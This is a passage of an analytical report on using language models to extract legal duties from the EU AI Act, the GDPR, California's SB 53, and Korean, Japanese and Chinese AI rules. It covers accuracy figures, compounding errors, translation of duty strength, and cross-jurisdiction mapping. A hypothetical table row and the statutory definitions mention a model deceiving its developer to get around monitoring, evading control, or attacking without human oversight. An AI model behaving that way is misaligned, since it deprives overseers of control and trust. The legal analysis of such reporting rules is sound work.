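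Vague definitions probably caused some of the splits. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The "unless" clause is a pre-condition under the team's scheme. Becoming aware of the breach could be another pre-condition or part of the specification that sets the deadline. Dal Pont and colleagues acknowledge that these two categories may be too broad. The choice of reviewers could also matter, since a strict expert would lower the scores of whichever law they read.

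For the journal study, a fifth expert reviewed the sentences and settled the disagreements. Accuracy on the AI Act was 0.93 for filtering and 0.97 for pre-conditions. Both studies report the same number of AI Act sentences in every class, so the second appears to have rescored the output of the first. If so, the improvement came from settling disagreements, not from a better system.

The published rates suggest that the experts had split on four AI Act pre-conditions and that three of those splits were resolved in the model's favor. If the 16 GDPR splits were resolved in the same proportion, the GDPR score would be 26 out of 31, or 84%. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of the apparent loss could disappear. The journal study covers only the AI Act, so the GDPR disagreements remain unresolved.

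Galli and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance. Alpha was slightly below zero for the addressee, the predicate and the beneficiary, even though accuracy was at least 0.97. They interpret the negative values for the predicate and the beneficiary as systematic disagreement among the experts. A more likely explanation is that alpha is unreliable when nearly every verdict is the same. For example, if two experts judge 35 answers and accept all of them, except for one answer that only one expert rejects, they agree 97% of the time. Alpha is still exactly zero, because verdicts this lopsided would produce the same agreement by chance.

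The experts in both studies judged finished answers instead of first labelling the sentences themselves. Accepting a plausible answer is easier than producing the same one independently, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The design also rules out calculating precision or recall. The journal study's abstract reports a "precision of 93%", but that figure is accuracy.

### How errors compound

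A compliance officer needs the whole duty to be right. That requires the filter to have passed a genuine duty and the model to have found the right addressee, action and pre-condition. If errors in these four were independent, the chance of getting everything right would be the product of the four accuracies, taking 0.99 for the score reported as above 0.99:

AI Act: 0.86 × 0.99 × 0.94 × 0.89 ≈ 0.71

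DSA: 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.74 ≈ 0.54

GDPR: 0.83 × 0.74 × 0.87 × 0.45 ≈ 0.24

About 71% of AI Act duties and 24% of GDPR duties would be right in all four respects, although every step scored at least 0.86 on the AI Act.

The errors are probably not independent, because a long sentence with nested exceptions is likely to cause several at once, and a strict expert is likely to reject several elements of the same duty. When errors cluster, the share of entirely correct duties is higher than the product of the scores. That share cannot exceed the lowest score, which is 86% for the AI Act and 45% for the GDPR. If the errors overlapped as little as possible, 68% of the AI Act duties would be entirely correct, and possibly none of the GDPR duties.

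The stages also depend on each other. Dal Pont and colleagues point out that if the filter passes a sentence that imposes no duty, the next stage will still look for an addressee and conditions in it. Nair and Anish measured a related effect in their pipeline, which derives software requirements from laws. When they removed the filtering stage and instructed the next stage to skip irrelevant clauses itself, average correctness fell from 3.81 to 2.81 out of 5 on the GDPR and from 3.61 to 2.63 on the AI Act. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated correctness, and its ratings had correlated well with those of human raters.

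Another reason the product is only approximate is that filtering accuracy also counts sentences the filter correctly rejected, so this accuracy isn't quite the probability that a sentence the filter passed contains a real duty.

How disagreements are handled makes a larger difference than any of this. Using the settled scores from the journal study raises the AI Act figure from 71% to about 88%. Accepting every answer on which the experts split would raise the GDPR figure from 24% to about 91%. The true GDPR figure is probably somewhere in between, but the published data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

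### A prompt refined on a fourth EU law

Nair and Anish's pipeline offers a partial check on whether the AI Act is easier to process. They refined their prompts on the Data Act, so the prompts weren't tuned to either the AI Act or the GDPR, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the GDPR. This fits the Bologna team's view that its AI Act examples helped on the AI Act, but it could also fit the experts having disagreed more about the GDPR.

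However, the two pipelines are designed to find different things. Nair and Anish distinguish a legal obligation from a clause that bears a software requirement. A law can require an official to do something that involves no software, and it can imply that software must do something without wording this as a duty. Their prompt has explicit guidance on rights, so it can identify clauses like the right of access that the Bologna filter discards.

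Duties of state are also easier to handle this way. "High-risk AI systems shall be resilient" needs little change to become a software requirement because the system is already the subject. The pipeline doesn't have to identify who is responsible, which avoids a common source of error. But a company reading the requirement still has to find out whether it applies to the provider or the deployer.

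The macro-averaged scores hide how few relevant clauses GPT-5 missed. The published accuracy, precision, recall and false-alarm counts together imply the following figures:

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses labelled relevant | 112 | 135 |
| Found by GPT-5 | 106 | 135 |
| False alarms | 61 | 113 |
| Precision on relevant clauses | 63% | 54% |

For someone tracking duties, this is a good result because false alarms do less harm than misses. One false alarm was Article 1(3) of the GDPR, which forbids restricting the free movement of personal data within the EU. GPT-5 classified it as a constraint on software, while human annotation classified it as a legislative principle.

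Requirements engineers without legal training labeled the clauses, usually with one person per clause. They agreed well on a shared set of 50 clauses, with an alpha of 0.81, but they could still have missed something a lawyer would include. Finding all 135 clauses therefore means finding all those the engineers considered relevant.

Although the prompt was refined on a third law, it also beat a classifier that Nair and Anish had trained on 80% of the labelled clauses from the two target laws. On the remaining 195 clauses, the prompted model had an F1 of 0.82 and the classifier 0.71. The classifier was small and made only one pass through its training data, so a stronger fine-tuned model might close the gap.

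Conditions were a weak point here too. Correctness was lowest mainly where exceptions or conditions qualified a clause, or where the clause granted a right. Nair and Anish's pipeline produced a requirement to "respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4" from Article 28(3) of the GDPR. A rater gave it 1 out of 5 because an engineer can't build anything from it without knowing the conditions. The pipeline processes each clause by itself, but it lists cross-references for the user to follow, and it found 84% of them in the GDPR and 87% in the AI Act. The Bologna system instead adds the text of cited provisions.

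Nair and Anish warn that both laws follow EU drafting conventions and that performance in other jurisdictions or legal traditions "cannot be assumed". They also say that their approach needs no configuration for a particular regulation, so it can be applied to newly enacted ones. Both can be true, since a pipeline can run unchanged on a foreign statute and still give wrong answers. Galli and colleagues are more optimistic and describe their method as adaptable "with minimal changes" to other regulatory documents. Their earlier results on the GDPR are a reason for caution about that claim, even if disagreement among the experts explains most of the fall.

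Some of the necessary changes are to how the text is prepared for the model. The Bologna system uses the EU database's paragraph divisions and a list of words common in EU drafting. Nair and Anish split laws into numbered paragraphs, attach lettered points to the paragraph above, and leave out recitals because these generally don't create binding duties in EU law. A foreign statute may put its definitions, exceptions or penalties in different places, so the same splitting rules could separate a duty from the words that limit it.

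## From the EU AI Act to California's frontier AI law

Researchers don't seem to have published any test of a classifier trained on one jurisdiction's AI law and applied to another's. The best available substitute is to compare two AI laws and work out where a classifier trained on one would probably make mistakes on the other. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a good match for the AI Act because it regulates companies that train the largest AI models, and many of those companies also have duties under the AI Act as providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The National Law Review lists SB 53's main duties as already in effect. Both laws are available in English and cover similar subjects, so most of the differences come from drafting and definitions. This comparison is a constructed example, and nobody has scored a model on it.

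### Two duties to report an incident

The EU column of the table uses the text of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the definitions in the amended Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) compiled, and the fines in Article 101.

| Field | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | SB 53, section 22757.13(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier developer |
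| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model |
| Harm covered | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or bodily injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk. One category, deception of the developer, requires no harm |
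| Recipient | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

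These duties differ in all six rows, although a search by topic would reasonably pair them. The penalties differ most. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the EU maximum is €300 million. California's $1 million penalty applies only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller frontier developer has to report the same incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it. A classifier that labelled the reporting sentence an obligation would be right for both large and smaller developers, but would miss that the penalty applies only to large ones.

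Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of late changes to the bill. A tracker that relied on an earlier draft would overstate the maximum tenfold, even if it extracted the figure correctly.

A mapping tool could easily match SB 53 to the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) instead of Article 55, because Article 73 has the same 15-day limit as SB 53 and Article 55 gives no number of days. But Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools, and not to general-purpose models as such. The July 2026 amendments make this mistake more likely. They added a paragraph to Article 75 under which some companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model report its serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The company, the recipient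 and the number of days can therefore all seem right even though the trigger for reporting is wrong.

### What the sentence leaves out

Detecting obligations should be the easy part. Under SB 53, a frontier developer "shall report any critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This provision passes all five tests that Koniaris and colleagues used for a reporting duty. It lacks the word "Commission" but includes both the reporting verb and the authority.

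The California sentence may be easier to process than the European one. Article 55(1) puts the provider and the word "shall" in an opening line, then lists the duties under letters. A program that splits the text at each letter would separate the reporting duty from both. The California duty has its addressee, modal verb, action, recipient and deadline in one sentence.

Much of the duty is still elsewhere in the statute:

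| Field | In the California sentence | Elsewhere in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "Frontier developer" | The computing threshold that makes a company one |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | A definition with four categories |
| Harm covered | Nothing | Injury, the catastrophic-risk thresholds, or deception |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A different authority in an emergency |
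| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | The 24-hour rule in the next paragraph |
| Penalty | Nothing | Section 22757.15 |

The AI Act has a similar gap for triggers and penalties. Its deadline is in the sentence that states the duty, but is too vague to give a specific number of days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific limits for companies that follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes these limits, which include two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

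Dal Pont and colleagues' system adds the text of any provision that a sentence cites, but it would not retrieve the missing definitions because neither reporting sentence cites the definition of its trigger. Instead, a separate section defines the terms for the whole chapter or law. A system would have to recognise "critical safety incident" as a defined term and look it up, then do the same for "catastrophic risk", "frontier model" and "foundation model".

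The lookup can also return the wrong answer because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that governs reporting, in the Business and Professions Code, includes the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which is part of the whistleblower rules, covers all foundation models and also includes theft that leads to property damage. If stolen weights caused only financial loss to a victim's property, the event would meet the Labor Code definition, but the developer would not have to report it as a theft unless the loss also met the catastrophic-risk test.

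Another sentence requires the Office of Emergency Services to "establish a mechanism" through which developers and the public can report incidents. It contains "shall", "report", "critical safety incident" and the name of an authority, but the duty is on the Office. A classifier that detects obligations without identifying who bears them could lead a developer to add this duty to its own compliance list by mistake.

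### A model between the two thresholds

Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, to decide which companies have these duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so presents systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A recital in the Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and is part of the definition of a frontier model.

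Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it in both places.

| Training compute | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 6 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 6 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model |

In the EU, the company has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its systemic risks and report serious incidents. In California, the model doesn't trigger any of the reporting or publication duties for frontier models. If the company also has a larger model that makes it a frontier developer, SB 53 encourages it to report incidents involving the smaller one. Some whistleblower protections would also cover the smaller model, because that part of the law defines catastrophic risk using foundation models rather than frontier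 models.

The company's legal position can change without any change in the law. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 5 × 10^25 operations would bring the model to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. The classifier can extract the threshold from the statute, but someone has to supply the company's computing records.

The EU threshold also creates only a presumption, whereas California's is part of a definition. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can contest the systemic-risk label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. California has no equivalent procedure for an individual model. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore have duties in California but avoid those in Article 55 if it persuaded the Commission to drop the label. Treating California's threshold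 as a stricter version of the EU's would miss this case.

Copying the California Department of Technology's explanation of the definition as plain text removes the superscript formatting, so the threshold changes from 10^26 to 1026, which would cover practically every model ever trained. A classifier that only labels obligations would miss this error, but an automatic plausibility check on thresholds would catch it.

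Both thresholds can also change. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make recommendations. According to the California Assembly's analysis, these reviews replaced an earlier provision that let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a legal instrument that supplements or amends parts of a law. A company therefore has to watch for new statutes in California and for delegated acts in the EU.

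### Events that count in only one law

The two triggers are similar enough for a topic match, but they cover different events. Applying the definitions to six invented cases gives the following results:

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's dangerous advice leads to one user's death | Yes | No, unless it involved loss of control |
| A hiring system built on the model breaches EU anti-discrimination law | Yes | No |
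| Thieves copy the model's weights, with no harm so far | No | No |
| In normal use, the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk but harms nobody | No | Yes |
| Without human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack that does $300 million of property damage | Yes | No |
| The same attack does $2 billion of property damage | Yes | Yes |

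The laws agree on two of the six cases. Because the cases are meant to expose differences, this count is not an estimate of how often the laws would agree in practice. A company that followed the Code of Practice might also have to report the copied weights in the EU, since the Code has its own category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The EU answers also involve some interpretation. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, but Article 55 concerns incidents involving a model. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't cover the duty for general-purpose models. A classifier trained on the AI Act would therefore start with a definition whose application to models is not entirely clear.

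*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU regime. It attributes this conclusion to a comparison by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), whose *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* explains much of the mismatch, although it doesn't use those words.

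Systemic risk is the closest EU concept to California's catastrophic risk. It is specific to high-impact capabilities and covers significant effects on the EU market, including through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU definition has no casualty threshold, while California's requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded control.

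California's concept is therefore much narrower in most respects. A model that spread discrimination through thousands of products could pose a systemic risk under EU law but not a catastrophic risk under California's. Even many deaths would count in California only if they came from a single incident and one of the three kinds of behaviour. SB 53 also excludes harm from information a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model.

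Gomez and colleagues put more weight on whether harm has to occur before reporting is required. They found that both laws usually require actual harm, which is a problem when a developer can see that weights were stolen or that a model helped with a weapon, but can't see what happened next. They identify California's deception category as the only trigger in either law that clearly applies without confirmed harm, and they treat the EU's fundamental-rights category as a partial exception. They quote the Labor Code definition instead of the one that governs reporting, but the deception category is nearly identical in both.

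They also tested their own eight-part framework on ten incidents to see which it would escalate for international attention. One involved non-consensual deepfakes that users generated with Grok at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score only two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the whole pattern scored four or five. Neither law has a rule for adding up related incidents, so a mapping tool could correctly report that the two laws agree here, although only because both lack such a rule.

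Ten incidents are a small sample, and the results depend on the researchers' judgment about each one. The comparison of legal triggers is more reliable because readers can check it against the statutes. It also weakens the supposed contrast between vague European standards and numerical American ones. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's financial-sector rules on technology incidents, which use limits such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption and require companies to combine related incidents with the same root cause. A classifier trained on a broad sample of EU law could therefore have numerical triggers in its training data before it is applied to California's law.

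### Risk assessment and published frameworks

The duties to assess risk work differently in the two laws, though they look even more alike than the reporting duties. Article 55 directly requires a provider to evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards and using outside evaluators.

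The Code of Practice brings the EU's rules closer to California's because it also calls for a safety framework. The Code measures in the table come from the summary in *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026).

| Field | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Provider of a model with systemic risk; Code signatory for the framework | Large frontier developer |
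| Trigger | Having such a model; the Code requires a framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | Being a large frontier developer; deployment also triggers a transparency report |
| Harm covered | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks |
| Recipient | AI Office, with access to an unredacted framework | The public, with limited redactions |
| Deadline | Access within five business days of confirming the framework; review every 12 months | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days |
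| Maximum penalty | Article 101 fines for breaching Article 55 | $1 million per violation |

A classifier would probably detect California's framework duty, since the provision names an actor and uses "shall" with four clear verbs. Mapping the duty to the EU AI Act is difficult because no sentence in SB 53 simply orders the developer to assess catastrophic risk. That obligation comes partly from the framework the company writes and must then follow. To find out what a particular company has to do, someone has to read its framework as well as the statute.

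Suppose one developer's framework promises outside testing before every release, and another's promises it only for models that exceed an internal risk threshold. The same sentence of SB 53 could then require different conduct from each company. A system that extracted duties only from statutes would list the same duties for both.

One of the ten subjects, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", could cause another false match. A similarity score would probably pair it with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. But the EU rule requires an adequate level of protection, while California requires the company to describe its approach and then keep to it. The two duties could reasonably be paired by function, since the company has to protect its models under both. They still shouldn't be labelled "equivalent", because SB 53 sets no comparable standard of adequacy for the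 company's approach.

The two differ more clearly on publication. SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework, while under the Code it goes mainly to the AI Office, and a summary must be published only under certain conditions. A classifier trained on EURO-5K would exclude the California publication duty because that dataset's label covers only reports to authorities. It should accept a separate California duty to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

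The Code is not binding. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't follow an approved code or a harmonised standard must show another adequate way of complying. A mapping tool that paired the Code's framework measures with SB 53 without recording the legal force of each would make a voluntary way of complying look like a statutory duty.

### American drafting forms

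SB 53 contains several sentences that could attract the wrong deontic label. These are predictions from the wording, not observed errors.

| Wording in SB 53 | Tempting label | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|
| "shall be deemed in compliance" | Obligation | Lets one act satisfy another duty |
| "shall have the burden of proof" | Obligation | Decides who must prove a point in court |
| "encouraged, but not required" | Obligation | Recommends an action |
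| "shall be subject to a civil penalty" | Obligation | Sets the consequence of a breach |
| "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law" | Prohibition | Limits the whole act |

The first row is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company if it complies in a specified way. SB 53 lets a developer comply by including its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that companies often publish with a model. Missing the clause could lead a company to publish the same information twice.

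A more complicated safe harbour covers incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. After that, failing to meet the standard violates California law, even if it comes from a guidance document that was not previously binding. Whether California law makes the federal standard binding therefore depends on decisions by the Office and the developer, neither of which appears in the federal text.

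The burden-of-proof rule is related to a rebuttable presumption, which requires a court to accept something until the other side disproves it. In a whistleblower case under SB 53, the employee must first show that a prohibited activity probably contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The statutory sentence that sets this burden would satisfy a grammar rule based on "shall" and a named actor, but it doesn't require the developer to do anything in its daily business.

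EU law has related forms, so these forms may not be entirely new to an EU-trained classifier. The 10^25 threshold is a presumption, and compliance with harmonised standards gives providers a "presumption of conformity". In its 2026 amendments, the EU also explained that codes of practice do not give that presumption. But a narrow set of labels, such as obligation, permission and prohibition, has no category for these rules. Adding a label for "ways to comply" would probably help in both jurisdictions.

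American laws also commonly begin bans with "it is unlawful to", though SB 53 uses "a frontier developer shall not" instead. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, uses the variant "it shall be an unlawful employment practice for an employer". The grammatical subject is "it", and the employer appears later, so a rule that connects "shall" to its subject could miss who has the duty. A current large model would probably interpret the sentence correctly, but a small classifier trained on AI Act bans might not, since LEGAL-BERT found none of the six prohibitions in Minkova and colleagues' test.

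The published bill also contains text that imposes no duties. It begins with a digest in which lawyers summarise what the bill "would require". The legislature then finds that reporting by frontier developers "is required to provide the government and the public" with information. Much like a recital in an EU act, this finding explains why legislators wanted the law. A program that removes EU recitals by their position or numbering would need a new rule to remove California's digest and findings, or it would count some duties two or three times.

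### The case for partial mapping

Mapping can still be useful because the laws use different terms for some similar concepts. California's definition of a foundation model refers to broad training data, general output and a wide range of tasks. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also centres on generality and a wide range of tasks. A tool that paired those terms would save a reader time.

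The risks overlap too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists the four categories of risk that get special attention in the EU Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three have clear counterparts in SB 53. A developer's biological risk team could therefore use one set of test results under both laws, while the developer's lawyers checked the legal thresholds separately.

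Similar wording does not reliably show which provisions of the two laws correspond. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as something that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The AI Act uses almost the same words to define an "AI system". Matching by text similarity would pair these two definitions, but the EU treats models and systems separately and gives their providers different duties.

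Comparing laws through a fixed list of questions avoids some of this trouble. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident reporting by whether there is an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, information sharing and a public record of incidents handled. SB 53 clearly meets the first two. For near misses, its deception category covers one kind of event before harm occurs. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, and anonymised annual summaries begin in 2027. These answers would help compare SB 53 with the EU's law even though the two laws use different names for an incident.

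Mapping should be easier where one legislature has borrowed another's definition. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as amended, adopts California's term "critical safety incident" and its definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. A classifier trained on California's categories would have a good chance of recognising the same events in New York's final law, though someone would still have to compare the two laws' deadlines, recipients and penalties.

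A partial match between Article 55(1)(c) and section 22757.13(c) is enough to send a company's lawyer to both reporting rules after an incident, but not to conclude that a report to the AI Office also satisfies California's law. SB 53's equivalence test applies only to federal laws, regulations and guidance that the Office of Emergency Services has designated, so an EU report cannot qualify however closely the texts match.

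## Korean, Japanese and Chinese AI rules and the wording of duties

The AI Act and SB 53 are both available in English, so a classifier can be trained on one and applied to the other without a change of language, although the drafting and definitions differ. AI rules in South Korea, Japan and China are originally written in other languages, and translation can easily obscure how strong a duty is. Each country requires businesses to do some things and only asks them to try to do others, and English versions don't reliably preserve that distinction.

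A company that makes no risk assessment breaches a duty to assess a system's risks, but it breaches a duty to endeavour to assess them only if it makes no serious effort, and perhaps not even then. Japanese lawyers call the weaker kind of duty 努力義務, literally "effort duty". Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also imposed an effort duty by requiring providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff "to their best extent". An EU-trained classifier's training data may therefore include effort duties, but they were probably labelled simply as "obligation".

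The table sets the key words of seven duties beside a literal gloss and the usual English.

| Provision | Original | Literal gloss | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 31(1) | 고지하여야 한다 | must notify | must notify |
| South Korea, Article 35(1) | 노력하여야 한다 | must make efforts | must endeavour |
| Japan, Article 7, first half | 新産業の創出に努める | strive for the creation of new industries | endeavour to create new industries |
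| Japan, Article 7, second half | 協力しなければならない | it will not do not to cooperate | shall cooperate |
| Japan, Article 8 | 協力するよう努めるものとする | are to strive to cooperate | are to endeavour to cooperate |
| China, Article 5 | 应当……添加隐式标识 | ought to add hidden marks | shall add implicit labels |
| China, Article 5 | 鼓励……添加……隐式标识 | encourage adding hidden marks | are encouraged to add implicit labels |

### One ending for two Korean duties

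South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 31(1) requires businesses that offer products or services using generative or "high-impact" AI to tell users so in advance. The Act lists ten areas in which a system can count as high-impact, including hiring and lending decisions, and lets the government add others by decree, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Under Article 35, which covers only high-impact AI, a business "must endeavor" to assess its system's effect on people's rights, in the words of the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

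Both Korean duties end in 하여야 한다 ("must do"), preceded by "notify" in one and "make efforts" in the other. A keyword rule that searched for the ending would label both as obligations. Brandsma and colleagues' grammar rule, rewritten for Korean, would do the same, since both sentences have an actor and a "must". The label is defensible because the effort itself is compulsory. But if someone later shortens the entry on a compliance list to "assess effects on fundamental rights", the list will misstate a duty to make efforts as a duty to carry out the assessment.

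The law also treats the two duties differently after a suspected breach. In Shin & Kim's summary, the minister's power to investigate covers the duties on transparency and safety and, for high-impact AI, reliability, but the list doesn't mention the impact assessment. Still, a tracker that discarded every duty to endeavour would also make a serious mistake. Under Article 35, public bodies are to give priority to products whose makers have done the assessment, so a company selling hiring software to a ministry has a good commercial reason to do one.

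In December 2026 both duties are in force, but the government is not yet imposing fines. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported a guidance period of at least a year, with investigations only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Chung (2026), writing in June, gives the grace period as one year. The wording of Article 31 does not show that fines are on hold, so a tracker needs a separate field for enforcement.

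### Who the Korean duties fall on

In Korean law, the term for who has a duty is harder to translate than the duty itself. The law places the obligations on the "AI business operator". Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) explains that this term covers both companies that develop and supply AI and companies that build their own products or services on a developer's AI. The second group is called 인공지능이용사업자, literally "AI-using business operator". A studio that uses OpenAI's Sora to make its own videos is in neither group, so it counts as a user and doesn't have an operator's duties.

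A tool that maps terms by literal translation would probably match Korea's "AI-using business operator" to the EU's "deployer". This would be wrong for the studio, because the EU term covers organisations that use an AI system in their own work, and for many Korean operators, because a company that sells a product built on someone else's model can be a provider under the EU Act.

English names for Korean concepts also change over time. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), which publishes English versions of Korean statutes, first used "learning data" and "domestic agent" in the Act's headings. For the amended Act, it used "training data" and "domestic representative" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), although the Korean terms, 학습용데이터 and 국내대리인, stayed the same. In the same update, the "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" became the "Presidential Council on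 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy", and in this case the Korean name had changed too. A program that compared the two English versions to find amendments would flag all three changes.

Even a careful translator can be inconsistent within one document. CSET explains in a note that it translates 기본법 as "framework act", following Korean government guidelines, although "basic act" is more literal. But the translation's list of high-impact areas cites the "Basic Education Act", whose Korean name also ends in 기본법. A person would hardly notice, but a program that looks up cited laws by their English titles could fail to find the right one.

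### Japan's three strengths of duty

Japan's AI promotion law mostly directs the government to support AI. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, it was enacted on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The chapters on a national plan and a strategy headquarters followed within three months.

The Japanese text of the Cabinet Office's bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, uses two main endings for duties. The stronger, なければならない ("must"), ends only three provisions in the body of the law. The softer, ものとする, states what someone is expected to do and ends 21. A translator could reasonably use "shall" for all 24. The verb 努める ("endeavour") can combine with either ending and appears in six provisions.

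Article 7 of Japan's AI law puts a weaker and a stronger duty in the same sentence. Businesses that use AI are to endeavour to make their work more efficient and create new industries, but they must cooperate with national and local government measures. Research bodies under Article 6 and citizens under Article 8 are only to endeavour to cooperate. A translation that rendered every verb ending as "shall" would give AI companies, universities and citizens the same duty to cooperate.

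English accounts of Article 7 differ in how binding they make it sound. The government's outline states that business operators "shall cooperate" and omits the duty to endeavour in the first half. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, says the first half "encourages" businesses to become more efficient, which is a little weaker than 努める, a verb that tells the business to make the effort itself. A classifier would find an obligation in the first account and perhaps nothing binding in the second, though both fairly summarize parts of the same sentence.

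Article 7 words the duty to cooperate strongly but doesn't name an action, a deadline or a recipient, so what a business must do depends on later government measures. The law prescribes no penalties. Chambers reports that on 19 December 2025 the government approved guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, and that it approved a national AI plan four days later. A mapping tool that searches the EU AI Act for a counterpart to Article 7 should return no match.

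Translation can also change who holds a duty. In the Chambers account, Article 16 "authorizes" the government to issue guidance to a business that violates its obligations, and the government may publish the business's name. This describes a power triggered by a breach. The Japanese sentence places an expectation on the state to study AI trends and cases in which improper AI use infringed people's rights, and then to give guidance, advice and information to businesses and others. It doesn't require a breach of Article 7 or mention publishing names, though "information" and "other necessary measures" may be broad enough to cover that. A classifier given only the English would probably get both the deontic type and the condition wrong.

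### Binding and encouraged labels in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which have applied since 1 September 2025. Article 5 contains a duty and a recommendation about almost the same action. Service providers must put an implicit label, such as the provider's name or code, in the metadata of a generated file. The next sentence encourages them to add implicit labels in forms such as digital watermarks.

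A classifier that matched the two sentences by topic would classify them as nearly identical, because both mention the provider, the act of adding and the implicit label. The legal difference lies in 应当 and 鼓励. Unlike the Japanese endings, 应当 can look weaker than it is. A dictionary translates it as "ought to" or "should", and translations of Chinese rules use both "should" and "shall", but under China's legislative drafting guidelines it is no weaker than 必须 ("must"). A model trained on English standards, where "should" normally marks a recommendation, could therefore treat the metadata duty as no stronger than the watermark provision.

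The labelling rules are also easy to miss. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 documents for their January 2026 overview of AI rules. The Chinese items they list include the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", on which Article 5 builds, but not the labelling measures. Their Japanese items are principles and guidelines and don't include the 2025 law. English-language inventories are likely to lag behind Asian legislation, and a classifier can't find duties in texts missing from its input.

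### Duties without a modal verb

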